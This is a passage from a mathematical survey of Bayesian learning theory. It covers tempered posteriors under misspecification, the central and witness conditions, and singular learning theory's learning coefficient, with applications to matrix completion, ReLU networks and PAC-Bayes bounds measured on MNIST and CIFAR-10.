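$$R(\theta)\le\frac1c\cdot\frac{\eta u+1}{1-\eta/\bar\eta}\;A_\eta(\theta).$$

For the proof, let $K=(\eta u+1)/(1-\eta/\bar\eta)$ and $g_\eta(x)=(1-e^{-\eta x})/\eta$. The function $g_\eta(x)$ is at most $x$, approaches $x$ as $\eta$ falls to zero, and decreases as $\eta$ rises. The inequality $-\log y\ge1-y$ gives $\mathbb{E}_P[g_\eta(L_\theta)]\le A_\eta(\theta)$.

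1. For $x\le u$,
$$x-g_{\bar\eta}(x)\le K\{g_\eta(x)-g_{\bar\eta}(x)\}.$$
The ratio of the left-hand side to the expression in braces increases with $x$, so it is enough to check the inequality at $x=u$.
2. For $x>u$, $g_{\bar\eta}(x)$ is positive, so $x-g_{\bar\eta}(x)\le x$.
3. Write $L_\theta$ as $\{L_\theta-g_{\bar\eta}(L_\theta)\}+g_{\bar\eta}(L_\theta)$, apply the two inequalities and take expectations:
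$$R(\theta)\le K\,\mathbb{E}_P[g_\eta(L_\theta)]-(K-1)\,\mathbb{E}_P[g_{\bar\eta}(L_\theta)]+\mathbb{E}_P\big[L_\theta\mathbf 1\{L_\theta>u\}\big].$$
4. The central condition makes $\mathbb{E}_P[g_{\bar\eta}(L_\theta)]$ non-negative, and $K\ge1$, so the middle term only helps. Moving the last term to the left leaves
$$\mathbb{E}_P\big[L_\theta\mathbf 1\{L_\theta\le u\}\big]\le K\,A_\eta(\theta),$$
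and by the witness condition the left-hand side is at least $c\,R(\theta)$.

The bounded-ratio lemma is a special case. In a correct model with $p/p_\theta\le V$, take $\bar\eta=1$, $\eta=1/2$, $u=\log V$ and $c=1$. The factor is then $(\frac12\log V+1)/\frac12=2+\log V$. The proof bounds $R(\theta)$ by this factor times the squared Hellinger distance, $2(1-\mathbb{E}_P\sqrt{p_\theta/p})$.

For the normal model with true variance 4, the exact ratio of excess KL risk to annealed risk at $\eta=1/8$ is 2. If $\theta$ lies within one unit of $\mu$, the witness condition holds with $u=6$ and $c=0.96$, and the general lemma gives a factor of 3.6, which is less than twice the exact ratio.

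### The bound on posterior-averaged KL risk

Combining the lemma with Zhang's inequality gives, in expectation over samples,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\pi_\eta}R(\theta)\big]\le\frac1c\cdot\frac{\eta u+1}{1-\eta/\bar\eta}\;\min_q\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim q}[R(\theta)]+\frac{\mathrm{KL}(q,\pi)}{\eta n}\Big\}.$$

The prior-mass condition again keeps the minimum below $(1+C/\eta)\varepsilon^2$. With probability at least $1-e^{-t}$, the posterior-averaged risk is at most the same factor times $\mathrm{IC}_\eta(\pi_\eta)+t/(\eta n)$. The model may be wrong and the likelihood ratios may be unbounded in both directions.

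For the coin, with $\eta=\bar\eta/2\approx0.018$, $u=\log3$, $c=1$ and equal prior probabilities, the factor is 2.04 and the bound is about $78/n$. The bound falls below the worse value's excess risk of 0.022 nats after about 3,500 tosses, half as many as with the Bernstein bound.

### Exponential tails

Requiring a fixed $u$ is sometimes too strong. Suppose only that $\mathbb{E}_P[e^{aL_\theta}]\le M$ for some $a>0$ and all members. Then losses above $u$ contribute at most $M(u+1/a)e^{-au}$ to the risk. This is less than half of $R(\theta)$ once $u$ is somewhat larger than $\frac1a\log\{1/R(\theta)\}$, so the witness condition holds with $c=1/2$ and a threshold that rises slowly as the risk falls. Members with risk below $1/n$ can be ignored, and for the others a threshold of order $\log n$ is enough. The bound therefore grows by a factor of order $\log n$, as in Wong and Shen's inequality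 for correct models, which Grünwald and Mehta recover up to constants.

The main application is to generalised linear models with a wrong noise distribution. If the conditional mean is correct, the predicted means stay in a bounded interval, and the outcomes have exponentially light tails, the posterior-averaged KL risk is of order $1/n$, up to logarithmic factors, for every $\eta<\bar\eta$.

### Allowing some slack

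When no useful $\bar\eta$ exists, a weaker version of the central condition allows a slack $\varepsilon$:

$$\mathbb{E}_P\big[e^{-\eta L_\theta}\big]\le e^{\eta\varepsilon}\quad\text{for every member.}$$

This is the central condition with $\theta^*$ replaced by an imaginary competitor whose loss is lower by $\varepsilon$ at every observation. Repeating the proof with that competitor adds $\varepsilon$ to the information complexity in the bound and leaves the factor in front almost unchanged. A smaller $\eta$ needs a smaller $\varepsilon$, and how quickly $\varepsilon$ shrinks with $\eta$ determines the rate. Grünwald and Mehta describe this relationship by an exponent $\beta$, with the largest permitted $\eta$ proportional to $\varepsilon^{1-\beta}$.

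A short derivation by Koolen, Grünwald and van Erven (2016), in *Combining Adversarial Guarantees and Stochastic Fast Rates in Online Learning*, shows that $\beta$ matches the exponent $\kappa$ of the Bernstein condition $\mathbb{E}_P[L_\theta^2]\le B\,R(\theta)^\kappa$. For bounded losses and small $\eta$,

$$\frac1\eta\log\mathbb{E}_P\big[e^{-\eta L_\theta}\big]\le\eta\,\mathbb{E}_P[L_\theta^2]-R(\theta)\le\eta B\,R(\theta)^\kappa-R(\theta).$$

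For $0<\kappa<1$ the right-hand side is largest at $R=(\eta B\kappa)^{1/(1-\kappa)}$, where it equals

$$\varepsilon=\frac{1-\kappa}{\kappa}\,(\eta B\kappa)^{1/(1-\kappa)}.$$

The necessary slack is thus proportional to $\eta^{1/(1-\kappa)}$, which means that $\eta$ is proportional to $\varepsilon^{1-\kappa}$ and $\beta=\kappa$.

In a model with a fixed number of parameters, the information complexity is of order $1/(\eta n)$, up to logarithms. Setting this equal to $\eta^{1/(1-\beta)}$ yields the rates from the earlier discussion of the Bernstein condition:

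$$\eta\propto n^{-(1-\beta)/(2-\beta)},\qquad\text{risk of order }n^{-1/(2-\beta)}.$$

For $\beta=1/2$ and $n=10{,}000$, the learning rate is proportional to $n^{-1/3}\approx0.046$ and the risk to $n^{-2/3}\approx0.002$. If the coin's bias $\delta$ is unknown and may be arbitrarily small, the expectation in the condition is at most $\frac12(3^\eta+3^{-\eta})\le e^{\eta^2(\log3)^2/2}$, so a slack of $0.6\,\eta$ covers every $\delta\ge0$. This case, $\beta=0$, gives the same $n^{-1/2}$ rate that the posterior had when $\delta$ shrank as the sample grew.

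### Heavy tails

If $-L_\theta$ has polynomial tails, $\mathbb{E}_P[e^{-\eta L_\theta}]$ is infinite and no slack helps. For this case Grünwald and Mehta compare $\theta^*$ with mixtures instead of single members. Their condition, which is weaker than the central condition with the same slack, is

$$\mathbb{E}_P[-\log p_{\theta^*}]-\inf_q\,\mathbb{E}_P\Big[-\frac1\eta\log\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim q}\big[p_\theta^{\,\eta}\big]\Big]\le\varepsilon.$$

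At $\eta=1$ the left-hand side is the most that any mixture of members can gain over $\theta^*$ in log-loss, and this gain makes hypercompression possible. In the example with three classifiers it is $0.637-0.549=0.088$ nats. As $\eta$ falls, the expression inside the infimum moves towards the average log-loss of the members, which is never lower than the log-loss of $\theta^*$. The logarithm also keeps the expectation finite for many heavy-tailed losses.

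Under this condition and the witness condition, the bound keeps its form, but the constants are somewhat larger and the learning rate is at most half as large. The bound holds only in expectation. A version with an exponentially small failure probability is impossible, because the theorem also covers estimators that minimise the loss on the sample, and these sometimes perform very badly when tails are heavy.

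The witness condition can hold even when losses have heavy tails. If the Bernstein condition holds with exponent 1 and constant $B$, losses above $u$ contribute at most $\mathbb{E}_P[L_\theta^2]/u\le(B/u)R(\theta)$ to the risk, so $u=2B$ and $c=1/2$ suffice. In regression with squared loss, the witness condition holds if the predictions are bounded, the outcome has a bounded second moment given the covariates, and no mixture of regression functions beats the best one. If the loss of $\theta^*$ also has a finite second moment, the slack in the mixture condition is at most a constant times $\eta$, and choosing $\eta$ of order $n^{-1/2}$ gives a risk of order $n^{-1/2}$ up to logarithmic factors.

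More moments improve the rate. If $\mathbb{E}|Y|^s$ is finite for some $s\ge2$, Grünwald and Mehta obtain $n^{-s/(s+2)}$ for bounded regression, or $n^{-2/3}$ with four moments. Their result is for a randomised version of least squares. They point out that the rate is not the best possible, since a more complicated algorithm by Jean-Yves Audibert achieves $1/n$. They do not know whether least squares and Gibbs posteriors are slower or their proof is too weak. The proof is too weak in at least one case. For the model $N(\theta,1)$ with a flat prior, the exact risk is $(s^2+1/\eta)/(2n)$, where $s^2$ is now the variance of the data. Its derivation used only the mean and variance, so it also holds for data from Student's t distribution with five degrees of freedom, where the risk at $\eta=1$ is $1.33/n$.

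### Comparison with the theorem for correct models

The rate theorem of Ghosal and colleagues and the theorems based on tail conditions make different demands.

| | Rate theorem for correct models | Theorems based on tail conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Correct | Correct or wrong, with the central condition |
| Learning rate | $\eta=1$ | Any $\eta<\bar\eta$ |
| Prior mass | Near the truth in KL divergence and in second moment | Near $\theta^*$ in excess KL risk only |
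| Entropy condition | Yes | No |
| Remaining-mass condition | Yes | No |
| Witness condition | No | Only for bounds on KL risk |
| Conclusion | Little posterior probability beyond $M\varepsilon_n$ in Hellinger distance | Small posterior average of $d^2$ or of excess KL risk |

When the model is correct, a learning rate slightly below 1 makes the entropy and remaining-mass conditions unnecessary, as in the earlier work on tempered posteriors. Markov's inequality converts the posterior average into a statement about posterior probability, but the radius must exceed $\varepsilon_n$ by a slowly growing factor.

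When the model is wrong, the rates are harder to compare. The misspecification metric can be larger or smaller than Hellinger distance. The same prior may also put less mass where the theorem needs it. Priors for correct models put enough mass on members with a small divergence $D=\mathrm{KL}(P_{\theta^*},P_\theta)$, but the excess KL risk takes its expectation under $P$ instead. If $p/p_{\theta^*}\le C$, Grünwald and Mehta prove that

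$$R(\theta)\le C\big(D+\sqrt{2D}\big).$$

The square root can weaken a guaranteed rate for the risk from $n^{-\gamma}$ to $n^{-\gamma/2}$. The earlier model $N(\theta,1)$ with $\theta\ge1$ and data from $N(0,1)$ has an excess KL risk of exactly $D+\sqrt{2D}$. At $\theta=1.01$, $D$ is 0.00005 and the excess KL risk is about 0.01. In generalised linear models with the correct conditional mean, $R(\theta)=D$, so the rate stays the same. Grünwald and Mehta leave open how far this extends to other models, and whether priors designed for wrong models would do better.

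They also acknowledge that their bounds for models with a fixed number of parameters contain an unnecessary factor of $\log n$, which Catoni's localisation could remove. For very rich models, other proof techniques sometimes give faster rates. The most serious practical limitation is that $\bar\eta$ depends on the unknown $P$. They had proved that a data-driven choice of $\eta$ works when the excess loss is bounded, but had no proof for unbounded excess loss.

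### A single condition in place of two

Syring and Martin assume directly what the central and witness conditions are designed to prove. For a measure $d$ of the distance from $\theta$ to $\theta^*$, their main condition requires constants $K,r>0$ such that, for all $\eta$ below some $\bar\eta$ and all small $\delta$,

$$d(\theta,\theta^*)>\delta\quad\Longrightarrow\quad\mathbb{E}_P\big[e^{-\eta L_\theta}\big]<e^{-K\eta\delta^r}.$$

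With $d=\sqrt{R}$ and $r=2$, this means the annealed risk is at least a constant times the excess KL risk. If $L_\theta$ is normally distributed with variance at most $b\,R(\theta)$, the condition holds for $\eta<2/b$. In the model $N(\theta,1)$ with true variance $s^2$, $b=2s^2$ and the limit on $\eta$ is $1/s^2$, the same $\bar\eta$ as before.

Their prior-mass condition is stricter than that of Grünwald and Mehta, because it also limits the variance of the excess loss near $\theta^*$. In return, the expected posterior probability outside a ball of radius $M\varepsilon_n$ is at most of order $1/(n\varepsilon_n^r)$, which shrinks as $n$ grows. For models with a fixed number of parameters, they also obtain the rate $n^{-1/2}$ in the parameter, without a logarithmic factor. These results bound posterior probability, but not the posterior-averaged risk when distant members of the model can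 have unbounded risk.

The single condition can hold near $\theta^*$ but fail for distant parameters, as with the absolute-error loss used to estimate the median. In such cases, Syring and Martin require the condition only on a set that grows with the sample size, and they use the convexity of the loss to show that the posterior puts little mass outside that set. For heavy-tailed losses, they cap the loss at a level that rises with $n$ and lower $\eta$ accordingly.

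Their upper limit on $\eta$ is also unknown in practice. Syring and Martin suggest a slowly shrinking learning rate, which hardly affects the convergence rate but may not fall below the limit until the sample is very large. With $\eta_n=1/\log n$, for example, reaching the limit of $1/4$ for the normal model with true variance 4 takes 55 observations, while reaching the limit of 0.036 for the coin with $\delta=0.01$ takes about $10^{12}$.

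## 2009–2026: Bounds for neural networks and other models with redundant parameters

In the bounds of Zhang and of Grünwald and Mehta, the information complexity of a smooth model with $d$ parameters is about $\frac d2\log n$ divided by $\eta n$. For a neural network with a million weights and 10,000 observations, this is 460 nats at $\eta=1$, which is useless as a bound. But the $d/2$ assumes that every parameter has a separate effect on the distribution, and in a neural network many settings of the weights give exactly the same function. Sumio Watanabe's 2009 book on singular learning theory used algebraic geometry to work out what replaces $d/2$ in such models.

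### Why half the parameter count is too large

By the Donsker–Varadhan formula, the bound on the expected information complexity has a closed form:

$$\min_q\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim q}[R(\theta)]+\frac{\mathrm{KL}(q,\pi)}{\eta n}\Big\}=-\frac1{\eta n}\log\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\pi}\big[e^{-\eta nR(\theta)}\big].$$

The expectation on the right is roughly the prior probability of members with excess KL risk below $1/(\eta n)$. In a regular model, which has a single KL minimiser and a risk that curves upwards in every direction around it, this probability is of order $n^{-d/2}$, which gives the $\frac d2\log n$ term.

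In the regression $Y=abX+e$ with $N(0,1)$ noise, $\mathbb{E}[X^2]=2$ and a true slope of zero, the excess KL risk is $R(a,b)=a^2b^2$. This is zero whenever $a=0$ or $b=0$, so the minimisers form two crossing lines. The prior puts much more mass near these lines than near a single point.

### The learning coefficient

The learning coefficient $\lambda$ measures how quickly the prior probability of good members shrinks as the standard rises. For small $\varepsilon$,

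$$\pi\big(R(\theta)\le\varepsilon\big)\approx C\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}\Big(\log\frac1\varepsilon\Big)^{m-1},$$

where the whole number $m$ is the multiplicity. In a regular model, $\lambda=d/2$ and $m=1$.

In the regression example, let $a$ and $b$ be independent and uniform on $[-1,1]$. The probability that $|ab|$ is at most $u$ is $u(1+\log\frac1u)$, and putting $u=\sqrt\varepsilon$ gives

$$\pi(a^2b^2\le\varepsilon)=\sqrt\varepsilon\,\Big(1+\tfrac12\log\frac1\varepsilon\Big).$$

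So $\lambda=1/2$ and $m=2$, although there are two parameters. At $\varepsilon=0.0001$ the probability is 5.6%, compared with 0.008% if the risk were $a^2+b^2$, for which $\lambda=1$. With 10,000 observations and $\eta=1$, the negative logarithm of the expectation above is 3.0 nats for $a^2b^2$ and 9.5 nats for $a^2+b^2$.

Watanabe (2024), in *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework*, defines $\lambda$ through the function $\zeta(z)=\mathbb{E}_\pi[R(\theta)^z]$. When $\zeta$ is extended to negative $z$, the largest $z$ at which it becomes infinite is $-\lambda$. If $R(\theta)=a^2b^2$, then $\zeta(z)=1/(2z+1)^2$. This is infinite at $z=-1/2$, so $\lambda=1/2$, and the exponent 2 gives $m=2$.

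Most risks are not simple products of powers, but a theorem that Heisuke Hironaka proved in the 1960s guarantees that suitable changes of variables turn any analytic risk into such products locally. *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory* works through the example $R=(x^2+y^2)z^2$. Substituting $y=xw$ gives $x^2z^2(1+w^2)$, and the volume element picks up a factor $|x|$. Each variable that enters the risk as $u^{2k}$ and the volume element as $|u|^h$ gives a value $(h+1)/(2k)$, and $\lambda$ is the smallest of these values. Here $x$ gives 1 and $z$ gives $1/2$, so $\lambda=1/2$.

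The advantage also depends on the prior. Statisticians often choose Jeffreys' prior because it does not change with the parameterisation, but it vanishes where parameters become redundant. Watanabe notes that this prior makes $\lambda$ at least $d/2$, which removes the advantage.

### Formulas for the two risks

A second number, the singular fluctuation $\nu$, describes how much the log-likelihood of each observation varies across the posterior:

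$$\nu=\frac\eta2\lim_{n\to\infty}\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i=1}^n\mathrm{Var}_{\theta\sim\pi_\eta}\big(\log p_\theta(X_i)\big)\Big].$$

Under the variance assumption discussed below, the risks averaged over samples are, for large $n$,

$$\text{posterior-averaged: }\ \frac1n\Big(\frac\lambda\eta+\nu\Big),\qquad\text{predictive: }\ \frac1n\Big(\frac{\lambda-\nu}\eta+\nu\Big).$$

The two losses differ by $\nu/(\eta n)$, which is half the posterior variance of $\log p_\theta(X)$. To leading order, averaging the densities before taking the logarithm reduces the log-loss by this amount. *An Asymptotic Equation Linking WAIC and WBIC in Singular Models* (2025) calls the relation between the two kinds of loss the equation of state of statistical learning.

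At $\eta=1$ the predictive risk is $\lambda/n$, because the total excess log-loss of the successive predictive mixtures is about $\lambda\log n$, and one more observation raises it by $\lambda\log(n+1)-\lambda\log n\approx\lambda/n$. The factor $\log n$ in PAC-Bayes bounds therefore comes from summing the excess loss over all the predictions, and does not appear in the risk of the next one.

The model $N(\theta,1)$ with data from $N(\mu,s^2)$ provides a check. Its posterior is $N(\bar x,1/(\eta n))$ under a flat prior, so $\log p_\theta(X_i)$ has posterior variance of about $(X_i-\mu)^2/(\eta n)$. The sum over observations is about $s^2/\eta$, and $\nu=s^2/2$. With $\lambda=1/2$, the first formula gives

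$$\frac1n\Big(\frac1{2\eta}+\frac{s^2}2\Big)=\frac{s^2+1/\eta}{2n},$$

the exact value from before. The second gives $1/(2n)$ at $\eta=1$ for every $s^2$, and the exact predictive risk is $\frac12\log(1+1/n)$.

For regular models with $d$ parameters, $\nu$ is half the trace of $V^{-1}J$, so the formula for the posterior-averaged risk reproduces the earlier one based on the Bernstein–von Mises theorem. In a correct regular model $\lambda=\nu=d/2$. In singular models the two generally differ, and *Statistical inference for quantum singular models* (2024) describes the geometric meaning of $\nu$ as still unknown. Plummer (2025), in *Singular Fluctuation as Specific Heat in Bayesian Learning*, compares $\nu$ to the specific heat of a physical system, which measures fluctuations in energy. The comparison needs care because $\nu$ adds up variances taken one observation at a time, which is different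 from taking the posterior variance of the total log-likelihood. In the normal example, the variance of the total is $1/(2\eta^2)$, whatever the value of $s^2$.

Watanabe's criterion WAIC estimates predictive loss without requiring $\lambda$ or $\nu$. It adds $\eta$ times the average posterior variance of $\log p_\theta(X_i)$ to the mixture's average log-loss on the sample. Its expected value matches the expected log-loss on new data up to terms smaller than $1/n$.

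### A simpler region can win for a long time

The formulas describe the limit in which the posterior has found the KL minimisers. Before that, it may settle elsewhere. Watanabe divides the parameter space into regions and shows that a region with smallest excess risk $R_k$ and learning coefficient $\lambda_k$ has posterior weight of roughly

$$\exp\{-\eta nR_k-\lambda_k\log n\}.$$

Suppose the region around the KL minimiser has $\lambda=50$, and another region has $\lambda=5$ but an excess risk of 0.01. The first region would predict better from about 4,500 observations onwards, since its predictive risk is $50/n$ and the second region's is $0.01+5/n$. But at $\eta=1$ the posterior favours the second region until $0.01\,n$ exceeds $45\log n$, at about 49,000 observations. Between these sample sizes the posterior concentrates on the region that predicts worse. Lowering the learning rate to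 $\eta=1/2$ prolongs this until about 104,000 observations.

### The variance assumption

Watanabe's formulas require what he calls relatively finite variance. There must be a constant $c$ with

$$\mathbb{E}_P[L_\theta^2]\le c\,R(\theta)\quad\text{for every }\theta,$$

which is the Bernstein condition with exponent 1. *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026) points out a consequence: all KL minimisers must give the same distribution, because $R(\theta)=0$ forces $L_\theta$ to be zero with probability 1. Redundant parameters are therefore harmless, but rival distributions are not.

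According to *Asymptotic Equivalence of Bayes Cross Validation and Widely Applicable Information Criterion* (2010), the assumption holds in ordinary problems if the model is correct or regular. It can fail when the model is both wrong and singular, as is likely for a neural network fitted to real data.

One kind of failure occurs when several distributions in the model are tied for closest to $P$, as when the only candidates for a fair coin's probability of heads are 0.2 and 0.8. *Asymptotic Behavior of Free Energy When Optimal Probability Distribution Is Not Unique* (2020) shows that the total log-loss of the successive mixtures then contains a term of order $-\sqrt n$, because one of the tied distributions fits each sample better than the others by chance.

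The assumption can also fail when the minimiser is unique. Let each observation be a pair of independent normal variables with variance 1 and means 0 and 1, and let the model contain only the pairs of means $(t,t^2/2)$. These means lie on a parabola. The squared distance from $(0,1)$ to the parabola at $t$ is $1+t^4/4$, so

$$R(t)=\frac{t^4}8,\qquad\mathbb{E}_P[L_t^2]\approx t^2\ \text{ near }t=0.$$

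The ratio of the second moment to the risk is $8/t^2$, which is unbounded as $t \to 0$. The total excess loss on the sample is about $nt^4/8 - tS_n$, where $S_n$ is a random sum of order $\sqrt n$. It is smallest at a value of $t$ of order $n^{-1/6}$, where the risk is of order $n^{-2/3}$. A direct calculation gives a posterior-averaged risk of about $0.26\,n^{-2/3}$, or 0.0006 at $n=10{,}000$. With a learning coefficient of $1/4$, the formula would wrongly give a risk of order $1/n$. The Bernstein condition holds with exponent $\kappa=1/2$, which suggests the correct rate of $n^{-2/3}$.

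This example depends on the exact values of the true means, but nearby values also cause difficulties. If the true means are $(0,\,0.9)$, the model is regular, but its Bernstein constant is about 20. If they are $(0,\,1.1)$, two different distributions in the model minimise the KL divergence.

In *Asymptotic learning curve and renormalizable condition in statistical learning theory*, Watanabe (2010) gives a condition under which the $1/n$ formulas hold even for wrong and singular models. He also studies a case where the condition fails and the risk follows a different law.

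### A theorem for finite samples

Watanabe's results are limits, and a network may have more weights than there are observations. In April 2026 Chenyang Wang and Yun Yang proved a bound in terms of $\lambda$ that holds at every sample size, in *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory*. It covers general losses, with $L_\theta$ and $R(\theta)$ defined through the loss in question. They assume constants $v,b>0$ such that, for every member and every $t$ between $-1/(2b)$ and $1/(2b)$,

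$$\mathbb{E}_P\big[e^{t(L_\theta-R(\theta))}\big]\le e^{t^2vR(\theta)/2}.$$

This limits both tails of the excess loss and implies that its variance is at most $vR(\theta)$. For every learning rate $\eta<\min\{2/v,\,1/(2b)\}$, the posterior-averaged risk is then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, at most

$$\frac2{(1-\eta v/2)\,\eta n}\Big[\lambda\log n-(m-1)\log\log n+\log\frac2\delta+C\Big],$$

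where $C$ does not depend on $n$.

The proof uses the two tails separately.

1. With $t=-\eta$, the condition makes the annealed risk at least $(1-\eta v/2)R(\theta)$. Zhang's inequality then bounds the posterior-averaged risk by a multiple of the information complexity, which still depends on the sample.
2. With $t=\eta$, the same argument limits how far the average loss on the sample can exceed the risk. This replaces the sample losses in the bound by $R(\theta)$.
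3. Choosing the best $q$ turns the result into an integral of the form $-\log\mathbb{E}_\pi[e^{-cnR(\theta)}]$, whose leading term is $\lambda\log n$.

The second step is needed only for the high-probability statement. The expected loss on the sample equals the risk, so the lower tail alone gives a bound on the expected posterior-averaged risk, and the leading term of this bound is half as large.

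In the model $N(\theta,1)$ with true variance $s^2$, the condition holds with $v=2s^2$ and arbitrarily small $b$. The limit on the learning rate $\eta$ is $1/s^2$, the same as under the central condition. For regression with squared-error loss, Wang and Yang assume that all regression functions lie between $-B$ and $B$ and that the noise has tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance $\sigma^2$. Then $v=32B^2+4\sigma^2$, and $\eta$ must be below $1/(16B^2+2\sigma^2)$. The ordinary posterior for normal noise with variance $\sigma^2$ corresponds to $\eta=1/(2\sigma^2)$, so the theorem never covers it. With $B=\sigma=1$, the limit is $1/18$, a ninth of the ordinary posterior's rate of $1/2$.

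### Matrix completion

The first application is to recover a $d_1\times d_2$ matrix of rank $r$ from $n$ noisy observations of randomly chosen entries. The model writes the matrix as a product $UV$, where $U$ has $H$ columns, $V$ has $H$ rows and $H$ is larger than $r$. Many pairs give the same product: multiplying $U$ by any invertible matrix and $V$ by its inverse changes nothing. The risk is the mean squared error over all entries. Wang and Yang derive

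$$\lambda=\tfrac12\min_{r\le j\le H}\big\{j\,d_1+(H+r-j)(d_2-j)\big\}.$$

Take $d_1=1000$, $d_2=20$, $H=10$ and $r=2$, which might describe 1,000 users rating 20 items. The minimum is at $j=r$, and

$$\lambda=\frac{r\,d_1+H(d_2-r)}2=\frac{2000+180}2=1090.$$

The model has $10\times1020=10{,}200$ parameters, half of which is 5,100. A matrix of rank 2 has 2,036 free parameters, which would contribute 1,018 if the rank were known. The eight unnecessary columns of $U$ and rows of $V$ add only 72, half of 144, because their contribution to the product vanishes when $8\times18=144$ numbers on the side of $V$ are zero, whatever the values of the almost 8,000 corresponding numbers in $U$.

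The published theorem has a sign error in the case where two values of $j$ tie for the minimum. It subtracts $1/8$ from a formula for $\lambda$, while the proof adds it. For $1\times1$ matrices with $H=1$ and $r=0$, the risk is $a^2b^2$ and the correct value of $\lambda$ is $1/2$. The proof's formula gives this value, but the theorem's gives $1/4$. The error does not affect the example with $\lambda=1090$.

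The constant is a more serious problem. Its largest term is

$$9(H-r+2)^2(d_1+d_2-r)\log(2rd_1d_2),$$

or about 10.3 million in the example. With a million observations, $\lambda\log n$ is only about 15,000. If the entries lie in $[-1,1]$ and $\sigma=1$, the best choice of $\eta$ is $1/36$, and the factor in front of the brackets is $144/n$. The term with $\lambda$ then contributes 2.2 to the bound and the constant contributes about 1,500, although the mean squared error can never exceed 4. A million observations are 50 for each entry, and simply averaging them would give an error of about 0.02.

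Wang and Yang describe their bounds as substantially tighter than those based on covering the model with small balls. This is fair for the dependence on $n$, but the bounds do not give a usable guarantee at this size. The constant comes from a series of crude estimates in the proof, and the integral it bounds may be much smaller.

### ReLU networks

A ReLU network applies the function $\max\{u,0\}$ to a weighted sum of inputs at each unit. Suppose that a small network with layers of $H_1^*,\dots,H_{N^*}^*$ units gives the true regression function, and that the fitted network is at least as deep and wide. Wang and Yang combine their theorem with a 2023 result of Shuya Nagayasu and Watanabe:

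$$\lambda\le\frac12\sum_{k=2}^{N^*}H_k^*(H_{k-1}^*+1).$$

This upper bound on $\lambda$ is half the number of parameters in the true network, whatever the size of the fitted one. If the true network has 10 inputs, 5 hidden units and 1 output, it has 61 parameters, so $\lambda$ is at most 30.5 even if the fitted network has a million weights.

The size of the fitted network can still affect the constant, for which the theorem gives no value. A ReLU unit outputs zero when its weighted sum is negative, so a region of weights switches off an unnecessary unit. The prior probability of that region does not shrink with $n$ and therefore does not affect $\lambda$. But if each of 1,000 unnecessary units is off with prior probability $1/10$, independently of the others, the constant can include the negative log probability that all of them are off, which is about 2,300 nats, whereas $30.5\log n$ is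 only 281 at $n=10{,}000$.

Wang and Yang extend the result to classification with logistic loss. This is the log-loss of a model for the labels, so their version bounds the excess KL risk directly. They verify the moment condition only for functions near the true one, but the theorem needs it for every function in the class. Larger constants can close this gap, because Wang and Yang also assume that the functions are bounded and that the label probabilities stay away from 0 and 1.

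The matrix and network results both assume that the true matrix or function belongs to the model. The noise distribution may differ from the one the model assumes, if its tails are light. If the true function lies outside the model, the moment condition can fail, as in the parabola example. The functions that a network of fixed size can represent also form a curved set, and the theorem does not rule out a true function near a centre of curvature.

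### Measured bounds on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Another approach is to estimate the complexity of a trained network from the training data. Maurer, Mirzaei and Pontil (2026), in *Generalization of Gibbs and Langevin Monte Carlo Algorithms in the Interpolation Regime*, first circulated in 2025, use an identity from statistical mechanics. Let $T(\gamma)$ be the average training loss under the Gibbs posterior with learning rate $\gamma$. Then

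$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\eta,\pi)=n\int_0^\eta\{T(\gamma)-T(\eta)\}\,d\gamma.$$

The divergence is $n$ times the area between the curve of training losses and its final level. At a high learning rate, a large network can fit random labels almost as well as true ones, but with random labels the training loss falls at much higher learning rates, so the area is larger. A PAC-Bayes bound that uses this area therefore distinguishes the two cases. If $T$ falls like $\lambda/(\gamma n)$, as in Watanabe's theory, the divergence grows like $\lambda\log(\eta n)$.

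The bounds are on the error rate, the share of new images that a network drawn from the posterior classifies wrongly. They do not bound KL risk, and a network with few errors can still have a very high log-loss if it gives the correct label a probability near zero when it is wrong. The Gibbs posterior uses a bounded version of log-loss.

In the main experiments, networks classified MNIST digits as 0–4 or 5–9 and CIFAR-10 images as animals or vehicles. Maurer and colleagues trained on 8,000 images, at learning rates $\eta$ from 0 to 8 in the notation used here. They sampled with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which adds random noise to ordinary gradient steps so that the weights eventually follow an approximate Gibbs posterior. The following results are for $\eta=8$, with a nominal confidence of 99%.

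| Data | Network | Test error | Bound | Calibration factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Two hidden layers | 5.0% | 8.6% | 0.77 |
| MNIST | Three hidden layers | 5.5% | 13.1% | 0.26 |
| MNIST | LeNet-5 (convolutional) | 3.2% | 3.8% | 0.08 |
| CIFAR-10 | Two hidden layers | 17.2% | 22.7% | 0.89 |
| CIFAR-10 | Three hidden layers | 17.8% | 28.1% | 0.24 |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-16 (convolutional) | 9.0% | 20.3% | 0.18 |

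These are close for networks with far more weights than training images (about 1.8 million weights in the first). With random labels, the two-layer networks had a training error of about 10% or less, but the bound correctly stayed above 50%. The bounds at $\eta=1/8$ already ranked the three networks on each dataset in the order of their final test errors.

The calibrated bounds are not guaranteed to hold. The theory covers approximate sampling, but Maurer and colleagues estimate that it would require step sizes of about $10^{-7}$, and their experiments used 0.01 and 0.005. They therefore multiply the estimated area by the smallest factor that keeps the bound for random labels at 50% or more. They assume that sampling errors distort the area equally for true and random labels, and support this only with a sketched argument for linear regression. For LeNet-5, calibration removes 92% of the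 estimated divergence, so the very tight bound depends mostly on that assumption. The uncalibrated bounds reported for a smaller MNIST experiment were somewhat looser but still informative.

On the full ten-class MNIST data, the gap between test error and bound was wider. A fully connected network had a test error of 3.4% and a bound of 24.7%, and a convolutional network had a test error of 1.8% and a bound of 20.3%. The best earlier bounds in the paper's comparison, for networks trained specifically to have good bounds, were 31.6% and 21.7%.

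## 2020–2026: Predicting with the whole posterior, and choosing the learning rate

Most of the bounds so far limit the risk of a single draw from the posterior, but Bayesians usually predict with the whole mixture. By Jensen's inequality, the predictive risk is never larger than the posterior-averaged risk. If the posterior narrows to $\theta^*$, both risks normally tend to zero. But when the model is wrong, a distribution that stays wide may predict better, and its two risks then differ however large the sample is.

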